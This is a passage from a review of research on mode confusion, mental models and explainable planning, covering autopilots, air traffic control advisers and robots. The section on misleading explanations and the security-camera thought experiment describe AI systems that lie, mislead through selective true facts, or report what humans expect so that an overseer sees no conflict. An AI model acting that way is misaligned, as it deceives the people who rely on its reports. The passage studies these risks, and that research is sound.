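It found a new conflict. If the pilot armed the capture and then selected altitude hold on the way up, the redesigned autopilot disarmed the capture while the pilot still expected it. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might have side effects, but they hadn't reported this one. Rushby changed the rule so that altitude hold only suspended the capture, which became active again when the climb resumed.

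The next run found a case in which the pilot armed the capture, the aircraft began levelling off, and the pilot pressed the capture button again to cancel. The pilot then expected no capture, but the aircraft was still levelling off. Rushby thought the best solution was unclear and made the autopilot ignore the button during levelling-off.

After that, the checker reported no errors. It had reached seven states and applied all six events in each, except for the one button press that the last repair had blocked, making 41 events in total. But the rule that blocks the press also stops the press from changing the pilot's expectation. The result therefore holds only if the pilot knows that the button does nothing at that point. A pilot who still thinks it cancels the capture would be surprised, so this repair changed the mental model as well as the machine.

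Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that flips the pilot's expectation at random, which produced numerous errors. Rushby then gave the autopilot a light that showed whether the capture was armed, and had the pilot consult it before every action. The errors disappeared when the pilot and autopilot were required to agree immediately after each of the pilot's actions. A good display can therefore compensate for forgetfulness, provided the pilot looks at it. Rushby's method doesn't cover limits on attention, however, and the captain in the NASA study had a tenth of a second to notice the blank window.

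Rushby's machines were also a demonstration, and he had "no idea" whether they accurately represented the real autopilot. A manufacturer would need to start from the autopilot's actual rules.

### A plausible pilot instead of a real one

A plausible generic model of how pilots think the autopilot works is enough to find designs that invite errors. Rushby accepts that nobody can read a pilot's actual mental model and write it down as a state machine, but any particular pilot's model would be too specific for this purpose anyway. Designers can get a generic model from training manuals, from human factors specialists, or from simple expectations, such as that pressing a button twice should undo the first press. If the autopilot can surprise someone who holds such a model, that is worth knowing even if many pilots understand the system better.

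Bredereke and Lankenau quote a stronger claim from Rushby's other work, that most reported surprises come from automation "so poor that no plausible mental model can represent it accurately". On this view, a mismatch is usually evidence that the automation is poor, whereas the repair assistant's designers treated it as evidence against the suggestion.

This answer works for reviewing a design, but less well for deciding whether to interrupt a particular person, who may know more or less than the generic pilot.

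Bredereke and Lankenau also define mode confusion more strictly, requiring a mismatch that matters for safety. The user must perceive the machine either doing something their mental model rules out or failing to do something the model requires. A user who knows that either of two things may happen therefore isn't confused when one of them does.

### Conflicts as dead ends in a diagram

Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, object that Rushby's method depends on assumptions about pilots' imperfect knowledge. They instead look for patterns in how the pilot and the autopilot can change the system's state.

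A Petri net is a diagram in which circles, called places, represent states, and bars represent transitions between them. Tokens in the places mark the current state. A transition can fire only if every place that leads into it holds a token. When it fires, it removes those tokens and puts a new one in each place it leads to.

Pizziol and colleagues use one token for the autopilot's actual state and one for the state the pilot has reason to believe it is in. Suppose both tokens are at "level flight". If the pilot presses a button to climb, both tokens move to "climb". If the autopilot starts climbing by itself and the pilot misses the signal, only the autopilot's token moves. Any transition that needs both tokens at "level flight" now can't fire. The researchers call such a transition dead and treat it as the sign of a conflict. A program can search for dead transitions without a list of everything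 a pilot might misunderstand.

Two variations cover other familiar problems, one where the autopilot cancels something the pilot has just done and one where a pilot's action changes a second setting without the pilot knowing.

Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais had earlier drawn the MD-88 incident this way in *What the heck is it doing?*, along with one of their own. In July 2011, a French research team was flying a helicopter drone towards its first waypoint when it started to rain. The safety pilot took manual control to land it and accidentally flew over the waypoint, so the software recorded the first leg as complete. When the rain stopped and the team switched back to automatic flight, the drone set off for the second waypoint. The operators had expected it to resume the first leg, so they thought it was malfunctioning and began to panic, although every step had followed the rules.

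The method still relies on a mental model, because the pilot's token is an estimate of what the pilot believes. The method assumes that pilots understand the autopilot's logic and make mistakes only when they miss a change. This is simpler than writing out a pilot's beliefs, but someone has to judge which signals pilots will miss.

### Ten pilots meet three predicted conflicts

To test the method, Pizziol and colleagues designed an autopilot modelled on several real ones and found three dead transitions in its Petri net. They then built all three into a 15-minute flight in a moving simulator.

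The ten participants flew light aircraft and had between 55 and 12,000 hours of experience. They were unusually well prepared, because the researchers told them to expect abnormal situations and had them recite the autopilot's logic correctly at least twice. During an hour of training, they also met all three situations and practised recovering from them.

The first conflict was an unwanted climb. Soon after take-off, air traffic control told the pilot to level off because another aircraft was 600 feet above. The pilot's aircraft was close to its maximum speed, so the autopilot raised the nose to slow it down, which made it climb towards the other aircraft. The display showed the new vertical speed in red.

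Later, a jet stream briefly pushed the aircraft over its maximum speed just before it was due to level off at 11,000 feet, and the autopilot switched itself off. The cockpit couldn't sound two alarms at once, so the overspeed alarm suppressed the disconnection alarm, and the aircraft kept climbing.

The last was an interrupted descent. The pilot was descending towards 5,000 feet when air traffic control asked for more speed. Near the maximum speed, the autopilot's speed protection commanded a climb, but the target height was below the aircraft. The autopilot was designed to fly level when the two conflicted, so the descent stopped.

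| Situation | Pilots who met it | Noticed | Managed it | Understood it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted climb | 9 | 2 | 1 | At most 1 |
| Silent disconnection | 10 | 10 | 7 | No count published |
| Interrupted descent | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The figures for noticing and managing come from the results for each pilot. They differ slightly from the researchers' summary, in which eight pilots missed the climb and every pilot noticed the interrupted descent. The eight pilots who climbed too far said afterwards that they had not noticed the mode change or the excess height, so at most one of the nine could have understood what happened.

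The unwanted climb came at a busy moment, and the pilots said they had been concentrating on entering instructions into the autopilot. When the autopilot disconnected, they were watching the altimeter because they were close to their target altitude, and they saw the reading keep rising. Half of them still took 18 seconds or more to begin a useful response, though they only had to press the autopilot button.

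In the interrupted descent, nearly everyone saw that something was wrong, but only one pilot could explain it. The others thought the autopilot had failed. An alarm would have added little, because they needed to know the reason. Pizziol and colleagues suggest displaying the reason, for example that the aircraft is levelling off because its speed is too high and the selected vertical speed is inconsistent. They also point out that designers can't always remove the surprise. An autopilot has to disconnect outside the aircraft's safe limits because no control program can fly the aircraft there.

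The experiment shows that people can fail to resolve the predicted conflicts even when they have just been trained to handle them. It is weaker evidence that the method can tell dangerous transitions from safe ones. The flight included no situations that the Petri net had classed as safe, for comparison, and the researchers counted their hypothesis as confirmed if some participants failed to resolve a conflict. They also acknowledge that the net may miss conflicts. The net treated the three conflicts it found as equivalent, although seven of ten pilots handled the disconnection and only one of nine handled each of the other two.

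### Advice copied from the person who receives it

Rushby and Pizziol's group each used one model for all pilots. In air traffic control, researchers have instead tried using each controller's own way of working as the standard.

When two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other, an air traffic controller has to solve the traffic conflict, usually by turning one of them or changing its speed or height. Several solutions are often equally safe. Controllers have rejected a number of automated advisers, and Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, asked whether they would accept advice more readily if it resembled what they would have done themselves. Strategic conformance is the degree to which a system's solution and apparent reasoning match the person's.

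No adviser existed that could reliably imitate an individual controller, so Westin's team simulated one. Sixteen professional controllers in Ireland first solved a series of short traffic scenarios by hand. After two weeks of preparation, they saw the same scenarios with a supposedly automated adviser. Half of its suggestions were that controller's own earlier solutions, replayed. The other half came from a colleague who had solved the same problem safely but differently, by choosing another aircraft, another type of change or another direction. The researchers rotated the scenarios and renamed the waypoints, and the controllers said they hadn't recognised their own solutions.

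Each suggestion also served as a question to the controller, who had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. If the controller didn't answer, the suggestion expired in some runs and was carried out automatically in others. The two rules produced no detectable difference, probably because the controllers nearly always answered in time, and Westin combined the results.

Controllers accepted 75.0% of the suggestions based on their own solutions and 56.6% of those based on a colleague's. They also responded faster to suggestions based on their own solutions, taking 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9. The effect is fairly clear for a study of only 16 people (p = 0.005 for acceptance).

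Traffic had an effect of almost the same size. Controllers accepted 74.6% of suggestions in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. Westin thinks controllers under time pressure may not have evaluated the advice fully. If so, accepting a suggestion doesn't always mean agreeing with it, and a system that counts approvals will overestimate how well it matches the person.

The most surprising result was how often the controllers turned themselves down. Of 256 suggestions copied from their own work, they rejected 64, or exactly a quarter. (TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a page about the follow-up project, puts the number at 61.)

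### How well controllers agree with themselves

Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, looked for the reason. They gave 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, the same traffic conflict four times, hidden among other scenarios. The researchers chose a conflict between two aircraft approaching each other at right angles because it has no obvious solution.

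Whether the controllers were consistent depended on how the researchers described the solutions. In one description, the researchers noted whether the first aircraft a controller redirected went behind or in front of the other. Seven controllers usually sent it behind, four usually in front, and three did each twice. In a more detailed description, the researchers noted which aircraft the controller turned and in which direction, and only three controllers consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. Under at least one of the four descriptions the researchers tried, every controller chose the same kind of solution in at least three of the four attempts, and ten did so in all four.

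This is weak evidence of consistency. Someone who chose between "behind" and "in front" by tossing a coin would make the same choice at least three times out of four in 62.5% of cases, so about nine of 14 coin-tossers would pass the test that 11 of the controllers passed. Trying several descriptions makes it even easier to find one that fits. The ten controllers with a perfect record are better evidence of a personal style. All five experienced controllers were consistent about going behind or in front, though they disagreed about which was better.

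Controllers' stated preferences also differed from how they had acted. Seven of the 14 had consistently arranged for one aircraft to pass behind the other. When the researchers later asked how they would like to solve this conflict, nobody chose that arrangement, and four chose the opposite. A personal model built from interviews would have contradicted one built from behaviour, much as people's drawings of a bicycle differed from the graphs built from their answers.

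The follow-up only weakly reproduced the original effect. The trainees accepted 14 of 18 suggestions in their own style (77.8%) and 12 of 18 other suggestions (66.7%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions of both kinds. Some of them said they had accepted advice they disagreed with.

The same study tested whether controllers simply dislike advice from machines. The researchers told the experienced group that some suggestions came from a controller and others from automation, although the solutions were the same. In questionnaires, the group rated the "human" solutions as slightly safer and closer to their own. But the group was so small, and rejected almost none of the suggestions, so it is unclear whether this bias explains the original result.

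In a later experiment, reported in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues replaced the recordings with computer-generated advice and tested three kinds on 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. Personal advice followed the individual controller's habits, and group advice followed the habits of the participants as a whole. Optimised advice used neither and was designed to keep aircraft safely separated with little deviation from the route.

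Six attempts at each scenario gave too little data to train a stable machine-learning model of each person, so the researchers created the personal advice themselves from patterns they saw in the recordings. Most controllers varied which aircraft they chose, which way they turned it and how much space they left.

The results were mixed. In one Swedish scenario, controllers agreed more with personal and group advice than with optimised advice. In one Italian scenario, they preferred the optimised advice, and even rated it as closer to their own solution than the advice derived from their own solutions. How far apart a controller likes to keep two aircraft helped to explain the reactions. Controllers whose usual distance was close to the one in the optimised advice generally responded to it better. Explaining the advice in more detail didn't increase acceptance overall, perhaps because it made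 an unwelcome distance easier to spot.

### A person's own style as the standard

A system that compares its plan with a record of what someone did last month will sometimes find a conflict because the person has changed their mind, and sometimes find agreement with a choice they would no longer make. In the Irish experiment, controllers withheld approval from exact copies of their own earlier decisions a quarter of the time. This gives a rough idea of how often such mismatches occur, and a planner that imitates people is unlikely to do much better on similar tasks.

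The test's level of detail matters as much as the accuracy of the record. If the test checks only whether one aircraft passes behind the other, many controllers have a stable preference that the system can follow. If it requires the same aircraft, direction and angle, it will flag conflicts over details that the controller never cared about. The finding about distances suggests that it is more practical to let controllers set the few preferences they care about and let the system optimise the rest.

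None of these experiments shows that matching a person's own style makes advice better. In the Irish study, every suggestion solved the traffic conflict, so rejecting a colleague's solution was neither right nor wrong. Westin warns that a system designed to resemble its user can gain trust regardless of how well it performs, and Westin, Borst and Hilburn concede that it will sometimes reproduce the user's errors. Such a system may also suit the individual but hinder the team, since controllers hand traffic over to one another and need to understand what a colleague has been doing.

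They still see a use for matching advice to a controller's style when a new system is introduced. The adviser would match the controller's style at first, then gradually move towards better solutions as the controller came to trust it. This might keep controllers from unreasonably rejecting a good system at the start. But the controller would have learned to trust the adviser on familiar decisions and would then rely on that trust to judge unfamiliar ones. For the change to be safe, controllers would need to know when the advice no longer matched what they would do themselves, and have some evidence that the new advice was better.

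## A robot that conforms to expectations or explains itself

An adviser that copies a controller's habits avoids surprising the controller by giving up some of its own choices. It could instead keep the plan it calculates is best and tell the controller the facts that make that plan best. Subbarao Kambhampati, Tathagata Chakraborti, Sarath Sreedharan and their colleagues, many of them at Arizona State University, have worked on both approaches under the name human-aware planning.

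A robot can plan with two models of the task, its own and an estimate of the human's. It can choose a plan that also looks sensible in the human's model (explicable planning), or explain something to change the human's model (model reconciliation). *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced the second approach, using the example of a robot that has to fold itself up before it drives.

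### Two ways to measure a surprise

Write C(π, M) for the cost of plan π according to model M, and C*(M) for the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. If π doesn't reach the goal in M, its cost there is infinite. The robot picks a plan that is optimal in its own model, and then works out how the same plan looks in the human's model, M_H:

gap = C(π, M_H) − C*(M_H)

If the gap is zero, the human can't think of a more efficient plan, and the robot has nothing to explain. A finite positive gap means the plan looks wasteful to the human, and an infinite gap means it looks impossible. The size of the gap doesn't indicate its cause, which could be that someone gave the robot the wrong goal.

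Comparing costs can miss a departure from the plan the human expects. Suppose two corridors are equally long and the human expects the robot to take the left one. If it takes the right one, the cost gap is still zero. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, note that a designer can instead measure the distance from the expected plan. One simple measure is the number of actions that appear in only one of the two plans, divided by the number that appear in at least one. Air traffic controllers who preferred their own solution to a colleague's equally safe one were reacting to this kind of distance.

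The robot's estimate of the human's model is written in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, though Sreedharan and colleagues concede that "there is, of course, no PDDL inside the human's head". They also assume that the human can find the optimal plan in their own model, but a designer can relax this by accepting plans that are close to optimal.

### Why the robot tucks its arm

The Fetch is a wheeled robot with an arm and a torso that moves up and down. It has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before driving, or it may topple over. Chakraborti and colleagues gave it the task of carrying a block to another location. Its best plan is to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, drive and put the block down. Tucking also lowers the torso, so the robot doesn't need a separate action to lower it.

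A human who doesn't know about the balance problem expects the robot to pick up the block, drive and put the block down. If every action has a cost of 1, the robot's plan has a cost of 4 in the human's model and the lowest-cost plan has a cost of 3, so the gap is 1. Three of the four actions appear in both plans, so the distance between the plans is 0.25.

Three facts in the robot's model are missing from the human's:

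- **A:** Driving requires a tucked arm.
- **B:** Driving requires a lowered torso.
- **C:** Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

The robot could tell the human all three facts, but the researchers want the smallest set that closes the gap. There are only eight possible explanations, so we can check them all by hand.

| Facts the robot tells | What the human now expects before driving | Cost of the expected plan | Cost of the robot's plan | Gap |
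|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| A | Tuck | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | Crouch | 4 | Impossible | Infinite |
| C | Nothing | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| A and B | Tuck and crouch | 5 | Impossible | Infinite |
| A and C | Tuck | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B and C | Tuck or crouch | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| A, B and C | Tuck | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Fact A is enough on its own, so the robot only has to say that driving requires a tucked arm. The researchers call this the minimally complete explanation.

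True facts can also make the robot's plan look worse. If the robot mentions only B, the human concludes that the plan will fail because the robot never crouches. The human reaches the same conclusion if the robot explains A and the human later learns B from someone else. The researchers therefore define a stricter kind of explanation, called minimally monotonic, which no further true fact about the robot can undo. Their example is B and C together, but according to the table, A and C would work equally well, because adding B leaves the gap at zero.

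The explanation with B and C has a flaw that the cost test does not detect. Someone who knows only those two facts would think crouching is enough, and might drive the robot with its arm sticking out. The explanation justifies this plan but doesn't teach the human to operate the robot safely, and the danger that motivated the example was an operator failing to tuck the arm.

### Searching for the smallest explanation

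Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten differences between the models allow 1,024 explanations. The researchers used A*, a standard search algorithm, to try the smallest explanations first. It starts from the human's model and changes one fact at a time to match the robot's. After each change, it computes the best plan in the new model and checks whether the robot's plan is as good. It tries single facts before pairs and pairs before triples, so the first explanation that works is also the smallest, which for the Fetch would be A.

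To save time, the program first tries changes that affect actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the human would currently expect. To find the stricter kind of explanation, it starts from the robot's model instead and looks for the largest set of facts it can leave out without ever reopening the gap. The facts it must keep make up the explanation.

Chakraborti and colleagues tested the search on standard planning problems after randomly deleting facts from the human's model. In four problems about a planetary rover, the models differed in ten facts, but one or two were enough to explain the plan. In four logistics problems with five differences, the explanations needed four or all five. The search was slow because each step involves solving a planning problem optimally. In problems about stacking blocks, it took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences and 48 seconds to almost two hours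 with ten.

### A longer route that needs less explaining

The robot can also combine the two approaches by taking a somewhat more expected route and explaining whatever is still unexpected. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) treats each explanation as an action with its own cost. Its planner minimizes the total cost of the plan and the explanations. The plan must work in the robot's model and be optimal in the human's model once the human has heard the explanations.

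In one example, a robot crosses a damaged building while a commander outside follows it on an outdated map. The robot's shortest route uses a passage the commander thinks is on fire. The commander also thinks another corridor is open when it is blocked. To justify the shortest route, the robot has to correct both beliefs.

A longer route goes through a door that the commander thinks is locked. When the robot opens it, the commander can see that it wasn't locked, so the robot only has to mention the blocked corridor. The robot could also clear some rubble that appears on both maps. The commander would agree that this works, but would wonder why the robot didn't use the corridor that looks open.

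Most actions cost 10, and going through the door costs 20. The shortest route therefore costs 80 and the door route 100, counting one step that the printed plan leaves out.

| Cost of each explanation | Shortest route, two explanations | Door route, one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 101 |
| 20 | 120 | 120 |
| 100 | 280 | 200 |

When the researchers raised the penalty for explanations from 1 to 100, the planner switched from the shortest route to the one through the door. They then replaced the requirement that the plan look optimal with a penalty for looking suboptimal. The robot still used the door but no longer explained anything.

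The robot's behaviour therefore depends on the penalties for taking up the commander's time and for leaving the commander puzzled. The researchers chose these penalties to illustrate the trade-off. A designer would have to estimate them for a real commander, and they would probably change during a rescue.

The method is practical to compute. It represents what is true and what the human thinks is true as separate facts, so ordinary planning software can handle both. It solved 39 of 75 test problems, while an earlier method that searched through models solved 22.

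### Agreeing on whether a plan will work

In *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind*, Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith test for a conflict differently, by checking whether the assistant and the human agree that a plan will work at all. The plan can be the human's own.

For a plan π and a goal G, VAL(π, G) is the condition that must hold at the start for the plan to succeed. The assistant perceives a discrepancy unless it thinks that both sides believe this condition is true, or that both believe it is false, so there is also a discrepancy if one side is unsure.

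Suppose Bob needs a medical kit and plans to fetch it from room A. His assistant, Alice, knows it is in room B. Bob's plan works only if he starts in the hall and the kit is in room A, so Alice notices a discrepancy. She can tell Bob where the kit is or, if she is a robot, carry it to room A before he gets there. Moving the kit takes four actions but leaves Bob's plan and beliefs unchanged.

Agreement alone is a poor goal, because a system could settle a dispute about its own plan by sabotaging the plan so that everyone agrees it won't work. Shvo and colleagues rule this out by letting the designer specify whose view should prevail. In their simulations, the planner chose to communicate in 74% of the problems that could be solved either by telling someone a fact or by moving things. They attribute this to their problem setup, in which communicating usually took one action and moving things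 took several.

### How people used the explanations

The Arizona State group also tested model reconciliation on people. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) is an empirical study with the same main title as the first paper, and the group presented it at a conference in 2019. It describes an experiment in which people had to do the explaining. Sreedharan and colleagues report results from an experiment with this design and from a second one in which people received explanations.

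In the first experiment, students saw a robot's plan on an accurate map next to a teammate's outdated map. For each of 12 plans, they marked the changes they would tell the teammate about. Twelve students only had to show that the plan was correct and optimal, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. Another ten also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave minimally complete explanations.

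The researchers expected both groups to leave out irrelevant details. They suggest that the first group saw no reason to, since the maps were small and there was no time limit. Because the researchers asked participants to mark changes on a map, the experiment can't show that people naturally explain plans this way. Many participants added written comments, and more of them thought map changes were necessary for an explanation than thought they were sufficient.

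In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander. For each of 12 maps, they decided whether the robot's plan was optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. People who asked for an explanation usually answered correctly. The researchers left out those who didn't ask, because they might have been thinking of a different map from the one on the screen.

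This experiment also tests whether the cost gap predicts when people want an explanation. Participants asked for one about a third of the time when the gap was zero and about 60% of the time when it was positive. The gap makes a difference, but a robot that relied on it would often give explanations to people who didn't want them and fail to give them to people who did.

The scoring explains some of the unnecessary requests. A right answer scored 70 points more than a wrong one, so an explanation was worth requesting if it raised the chance of a right answer by more than about 7 percentage points. This low threshold makes it harder to understand why people didn't ask when they needed an explanation. The researchers suspect that people often couldn't work out the best route even on their own map, so they didn't notice that the robot's plan looked suboptimal.

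Shvo and colleagues got clearer results from 40 people recruited online. The researchers told participants that a supply tent was at the east end of a base, when it was at the west end, and asked them to plan how to fetch supplies. Nobody produced a workable plan at first, but all 40 did after a virtual assistant corrected the mistake. In a second scenario, the share who correctly predicted a teammate's plan rose from 5% to 95%. But the researchers had planted the false belief themselves, so the assistant knew exactly what to correct. In practice, an assistant would first have to find the false belief, which is harder than correcting it.

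### When nobody knows the human's model

The Fetch can choose its one-sentence explanation only because it has a complete list of what the human doesn't know. The 2020 survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* acknowledges that the original work assumed such a list.

One reply is to plan for several possible human models at once. If the robot is unsure about k facts, there are 2^k possible models, and it can look for an explanation that works in all of them. Or it can ask the human about some of the facts first. In one of the block-stacking problems that Sreedharan and colleagues tested, an explanation covering every possibility contained six facts. Asking three questions first reduced it to five, so the human dealt with eight items instead of six.

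Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, do without a model of the human by waiting for a complaint. Their robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair. If the user asks why it can't grasp the greenish cup, a language model compares the question with the robot's records and looks for one of five explanations:

- The robot doesn't know this kind of object.
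- It knows the object but hasn't detected one nearby.
- It has never learned the action.
- Something has to happen first, such as opening a door.
- Nothing is wrong, and the robot can do what the user wants.

The robot can tell what the user believes from the question, so it doesn't need to estimate anything else. The researchers tested the system on 40 recorded situations, three times each. It correctly explained undetected objects every time and unmet preconditions 78.8% of the time. Some errors came from the robot's vocabulary. It had stored a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for an Ikea bag. Adding a glossary of such terms raised the accuracy to 92.4%.

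The researchers haven't yet tested whether the explanations help users. The method also works only after the user has noticed a problem, so the robot can't use it to predict whether its next action will surprise the user.

*Fix the Mind, Not the Move* (Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes SENSEI, a system from the University of Southern California that instead infers people's misconceptions from their actions. Its inputs are an expert's model of a task, the expert's actions and a learner's actions. One neural network predicts which parts of the expert's model the learner has wrong, and another predicts what the learner believes instead. The system then writes a tip to correct the misconception. The researchers trained SENSEI on simulated learners who misclassified objects, ignored side effects or lacked a skill.

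In a test of SENSEI, 20 people played a cooking game without two pieces of information each, such as how to open a locked door. SENSEI found 89.5% of these gaps, but only 55.5% of its corrections were needed. Players reported an average of 1.90 helpful tips and 1.64 unhelpful ones per session, and rated the help 4.27 out of 5. On their second attempt, the overlap between their steps and the expert's rose from 0.736 to 0.844. Everyone received the tips, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

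An unnecessary tip wastes a few seconds of a player's time. If a robot used the same diagnoses to decide when to interrupt a surgeon, nearly half of its interruptions might be pointless. SENSEI also assumes that people act rationally on their beliefs. It would probably misjudge someone like Kempton's interviewee Bill, whose thermostat settings didn't show what he believed.

### When the robot is the one in error

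In both SENSEI and the original form of model reconciliation, every correction moves the human's model towards the robot's or the expert's. If the Fetch had a faulty sensor and wrongly recorded its torso as raised, it would still search for the facts that would make its mistake look sensible. Sreedharan and colleagues accept that the robot's model may be wrong and say that a longer dialogue might then be needed to correct it.

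Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, propose such a dialogue. The human and the robot each have a plan and a prediction of the other's plan. Reconciliation is complete when both predictions are close enough to the real plans:

d(human's prediction, robot's plan) < ε and d(robot's prediction, human's plan) < ε

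Here d is a distance between plans, and ε is the largest difference the designer will tolerate. The human can start the dialogue by interrupting. If the human does something the robot didn't predict, the robot starts the dialogue by describing what it expected and asking the human to clarify. A language model then decides whether the human or the robot is missing a fact. If the human is, the robot explains the fact and asks the human to repeat it back.

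Moorman and colleagues planned to test this with people and a robot organizing a dinner party, but they report no results. In the planned test, each side would start with true but incomplete facts, so combining them would always give the right answer. Contradictions are harder to handle, such as when the human says the oven is off but the robot's sensor indicates it is on. The formula, like Wen's distances, can't show which side is wrong.

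The wheelchair robot does let the user correct it. If it refuses to do something because it has recorded the microwave as closed, the user can say that the microwave is open, and the robot changes its record. If the user wants an object that the robot hasn't detected, the robot first looks for it in the camera image. But it accepts what the user says about the microwave without checking, which is reasonable if the user can see the door but risky otherwise.

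*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a way for users to challenge a robot's plan without having to prove it wrong. The user adds a constraint, such as requiring the robot to use the left corridor, and the planner shows the best plan that satisfies it. After seeing the alternatives, the user may accept the original plan or decide that their own is better. But comparing plans doesn't correct any mistake in the robot's model that led it to choose the worse one.

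### Explanations that mislead

The 2017 algorithm searches for facts that will make a person accept the robot's plan, and every change it makes to the human's model has to agree with the robot's own model. Without that rule, the same search could easily produce convincing lies, and a false explanation may be shorter than the true one.

*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) asks people to judge such cases. In one scenario, a rescue team takes a winding route, and a teammate with the old map of the building can't see why. Saying that a door on the left is blocked would explain the route, but the team never used that information when planning. People are asked whether it is still fine to give that explanation. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (Kambhampati, 2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells you white lies to make you eat healthily.

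One response is to keep the rule that explanations must be true. Shvo and colleagues build a similar rule into their planner, so that an assistant can tell someone a fact only if it believes that fact itself. But a designer can remove either rule, and Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) discuss in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* how the same methods could be used to deceive an adversary.

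Truthfulness isn't enough, because a robot can mislead people by choosing which facts to mention. The Fetch's explanation with facts B and C was true, but it left the human thinking that an outstretched arm was safe. The robot misled the human by accident, because it was looking for a short explanation. A robot trying to get approval for a bad plan could do the same on purpose. The stricter kind of explanation offers some protection, since no further fact from the robot's model can make the plan look worse. But it protects only the judgement that this plan is the best one, and the human may still draw wrong conclusions about everything else.

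### When the AI's concepts have no human counterpart

All these methods assume that the robot can express its facts in terms the human already uses. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that many modern systems learn internal representations that may not translate directly into those terms.

Suppose a hospital's AI tracks individual strains of bacteria, while a patient thinks only in terms of being sick or well. To answer the patient's questions, the AI should use its own model to work out what is happening, then translate the result into the patient's terms. The translation loses detail, but this may not matter much if the AI can still describe the consequences the patient cares about, such as a fever next week.

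The bigger worry is that training may not produce this translation at all. The AI could instead learn to predict what a person would conclude from the available observations, which would also produce answers that people approve of. This could be easier to learn because it doesn't require matching the AI's concepts to human ones. Both methods give the same answers when the observations are reliable, so ordinary training examples may not distinguish them.

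When observations are misleading, an AI that predicts what a human would conclude can give a different answer from one that reports what it knows. Suppose someone has tampered with a security camera so that it always shows an empty room. The AI's own model may include the tampering, but if the AI has learned to predict human conclusions, it will say that the room is empty. The guard watching the screen expects that answer, so comparing it with the guard's expectation reveals no conflict and is no use as a safeguard in this case. This is a thought experiment, and real people and neural networks may not have such tidy models of the world.

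## A surprising plan as a sign that the goal was misstated

The Fetch robot's explanation of why it tucked its arm assumes that the person gave it the right goal and only lacked a fact about balance. But a surprising plan can also mean that the goal left something out. People state goals based on their beliefs about how a task works, and they rarely mention what they expect to happen anyway. If those beliefs are wrong, an AI that follows the stated goal exactly can produce an outcome the person didn't want.

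Malek Mechergui and Sarath Sreedharan of Colorado State University developed two methods based on this idea. In both, the robot works out what the person must have expected and asks about the parts it can't deliver. *Goal Alignment* (2024) starts from a goal written as a set of facts, while *Expectation Alignment* (2024) starts from a reward function, which gives the robot points for what it does.

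### A cup of tea and a ladder

In the example from *Goal Alignment*, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The nearest leaves, at the bottom of the kitchen cupboard, are poor, and a robot looking for the shortest plan would use them. The user wants good tea but doesn't think to mention it. They do suggest that the robot fetch a ladder, put it next to the cupboard, climb up, take the good leaves and make the tea. The user doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders.

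The robot can still learn from the plan. It has the following information:

- its own model of the kitchen and of what it can do
- an estimate of the user's model, in which the robot can climb
- the stated goal G_H, which is that tea is made
- the user's plan π_H

The planner can also ask the human whether any fact is part of the true goal, G*. The stated goal, G_H, is misaligned if some sequence of actions achieves it but not G*, such as making tea with the poor leaves.

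The robot simulates the user's plan in its estimate of the user's model and looks at the final state, S_H. In that state the tea is made from good leaves, the ladder is next to the cupboard, and the robot has used the ladder. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the plan would give the user everything they want if their beliefs were true. The true goal therefore includes at least the stated goal and at most the whole expected state:

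G_H ⊆ G* ⊆ S_H

This test compares outcomes, so the robot can make the tea in a way the user never imagined. If the robot can achieve everything in S_H, it does so without asking. Here it can't achieve everything in S_H because it can't use the ladder.

### Choosing the question

Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that nobody would think to specify that tea must be made with water. But most people could easily say whether they would mind if it wasn't. The robot therefore asks about one fact at a time, because a general question such as "Are you sure you only want tea?" wouldn't help.

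To choose a fact, it first looks for apparently wasted effort in the user's plan. Fetching a ladder makes little sense if any tea will do. The probability that a fact f belongs to the goal is

p(f ∈ G*) ∝ e^(−β |C(π_H) − C(π_f)|)

where C counts the actions in a plan, and π_f is the shortest plan in the user's model that achieves both the stated goal and f. A higher β means the robot assumes the user plans more rationally. Using good leaves and using the ladder would each explain the extra steps, so both get a high probability.

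The robot then estimates how much each answer would settle:

value of asking about f = p × V(yes) + (1 − p) × V(no)

V is a rough measure of how certain the robot would be about whether it can achieve the true goal. If the user says that using the ladder matters, the robot knows it can't achieve the goal, and if the user says it doesn't matter, the robot knows it can, because everything else in S_H is achievable. V is 1 for either answer, so no question has a higher value.

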